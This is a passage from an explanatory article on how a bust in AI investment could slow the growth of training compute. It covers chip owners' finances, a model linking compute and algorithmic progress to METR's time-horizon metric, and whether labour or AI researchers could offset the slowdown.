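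Labs owned by profitable companies would be in a better position. Google, for example, can fund research with profits from its other businesses and could rent or buy capacity that weaker competitors gave up. The world's largest training run might therefore keep growing while the typical lab's largest run shrank.

If chip owners failed, the total stock of chips would not change unless someone switched the machines off. CoreWeave has 51 data centres and $72 billion in liabilities. It leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter terms, so a fall in rents would cut its income long before its leases ended. If it defaulted, its creditors would still want its chips to earn rent. If rents halved, a lab with cash could double its capacity for the same money, a one-time gain equal to five months of the recent growth in the largest training runs.

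A bust may also leave less spare capacity than the size of the boom suggests. In the telecom crash, companies went bankrupt after they had buried the fibre. In August 2026, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online and plans for nearly 500,000. Another neocloud, Nebius, has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned data centres, Parekh reports. If these companies failed now, much of the capacity they had promised would never be built, so nobody could buy it cheaply.

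### From compute to capability

A slowdown in training compute matters mainly for its effect on what AI systems will be able to do. Whitfill and colleagues measure those capabilities with the *time horizon*, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

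Whitfill and colleagues argue that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will also grow half as fast. At first sight this is surprising, since better algorithms have contributed about as much as extra compute. Their answer is that finding better algorithms takes compute too. The model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is how much the algorithms multiply its effect. *E* is the compute used for experiments. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement in algorithms takes more experiments than the last. The argument then goes as follows:

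1. Growth in the time horizon equals the growth of *C* plus the growth of *A*, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the horizon responds to compute.
2. Because improvements get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experiments keep growing. In the long run, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.
3. If labs divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to that rate.
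4. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the factor in the first step must have been constant.

The last step would hold for other models too, and the factor may not stay constant. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms hardly vary with size. Doubling training compute raised the time horizon by about 37%, and a single slope explained 91–95% of the variation within each group of models. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

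They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

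These projections assume that spending grows more slowly, not that it falls. For OpenAI, compute and the time horizon had each grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's research compute grew only as fast as the world's stock of compute in the main bust scenario, the time horizon's doubling time would be 20 months in the first year and 27 months in the second.

The slowdown might take longer to appear, because the proportional rule describes only where algorithmic progress settles after a change in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of that adjustment happens within months at recent growth rates. In their equations, the adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly, so it would take nearly three times as long in the first year of this bust. During that time, labs would still benefit from experiments they ran during the boom.

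### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

The proportional rule depends on the claim that experiments limit algorithmic progress. If good ideas come mainly from people, or from AI systems doing research, a chip shortage should slow that progress less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have been multiplying the effect of training compute by 3.5 each year. The table shows what different assumptions about algorithmic progress imply for the first year of the bust, when compute grows 1.53-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

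| Algorithmic progress in the bust | Yearly improvement | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.6-fold | 20 months |
| Continues as before | 3.5-fold | 10 months |
| Speeds up enough to compensate fully | 7.5-fold | 7 months |

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, overall progress would continue at about two-thirds of its earlier pace during the bust. But the 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithmic progress does not depend on compute, a bust matters less the more algorithms have contributed in the past.

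Some people expect AI systems to become good enough at research to accelerate progress without more chips. In this scenario, called a *software-only singularity*, AI systems would improve AI software, and the improved systems would do still better research. The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts would fail once such a process began.

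They also consider a version in which research depends on both labour and compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on labour. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute would still grow more slowly. A bust might also stop the hiring. One of Todd's readers argues that investment draws people into the field, so a crash would slow the growth of both labour and compute.

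In this version, the paper's estimates for OpenAI imply that research labour would have to grow roughly 2.3-fold a year to keep algorithms improving at their earlier rate during the first year of the bust. To make up for the slower growth in training compute as well, it would have to grow almost eightfold a year. No lab could hire people that fast. AI systems doing research could conceivably multiply at that rate, but they also run on chips, and the stock of chips would be growing only 1.53-fold. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from making each system more capable or able to run on less compute.

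Even eightfold growth would be enough only if labour can substitute for experiments as easily as the equation assumes. A large experiment may be the only way to find out whether an idea works at scale, in which case ten times as many researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. If AI researchers learned to choose better experiments or to get reliable answers from small ones, a lab could keep improving its algorithms quickly through a bust. Data from 2019–2025 cannot show which would happen, because compute grew rapidly throughout and AI systems did little of the research.
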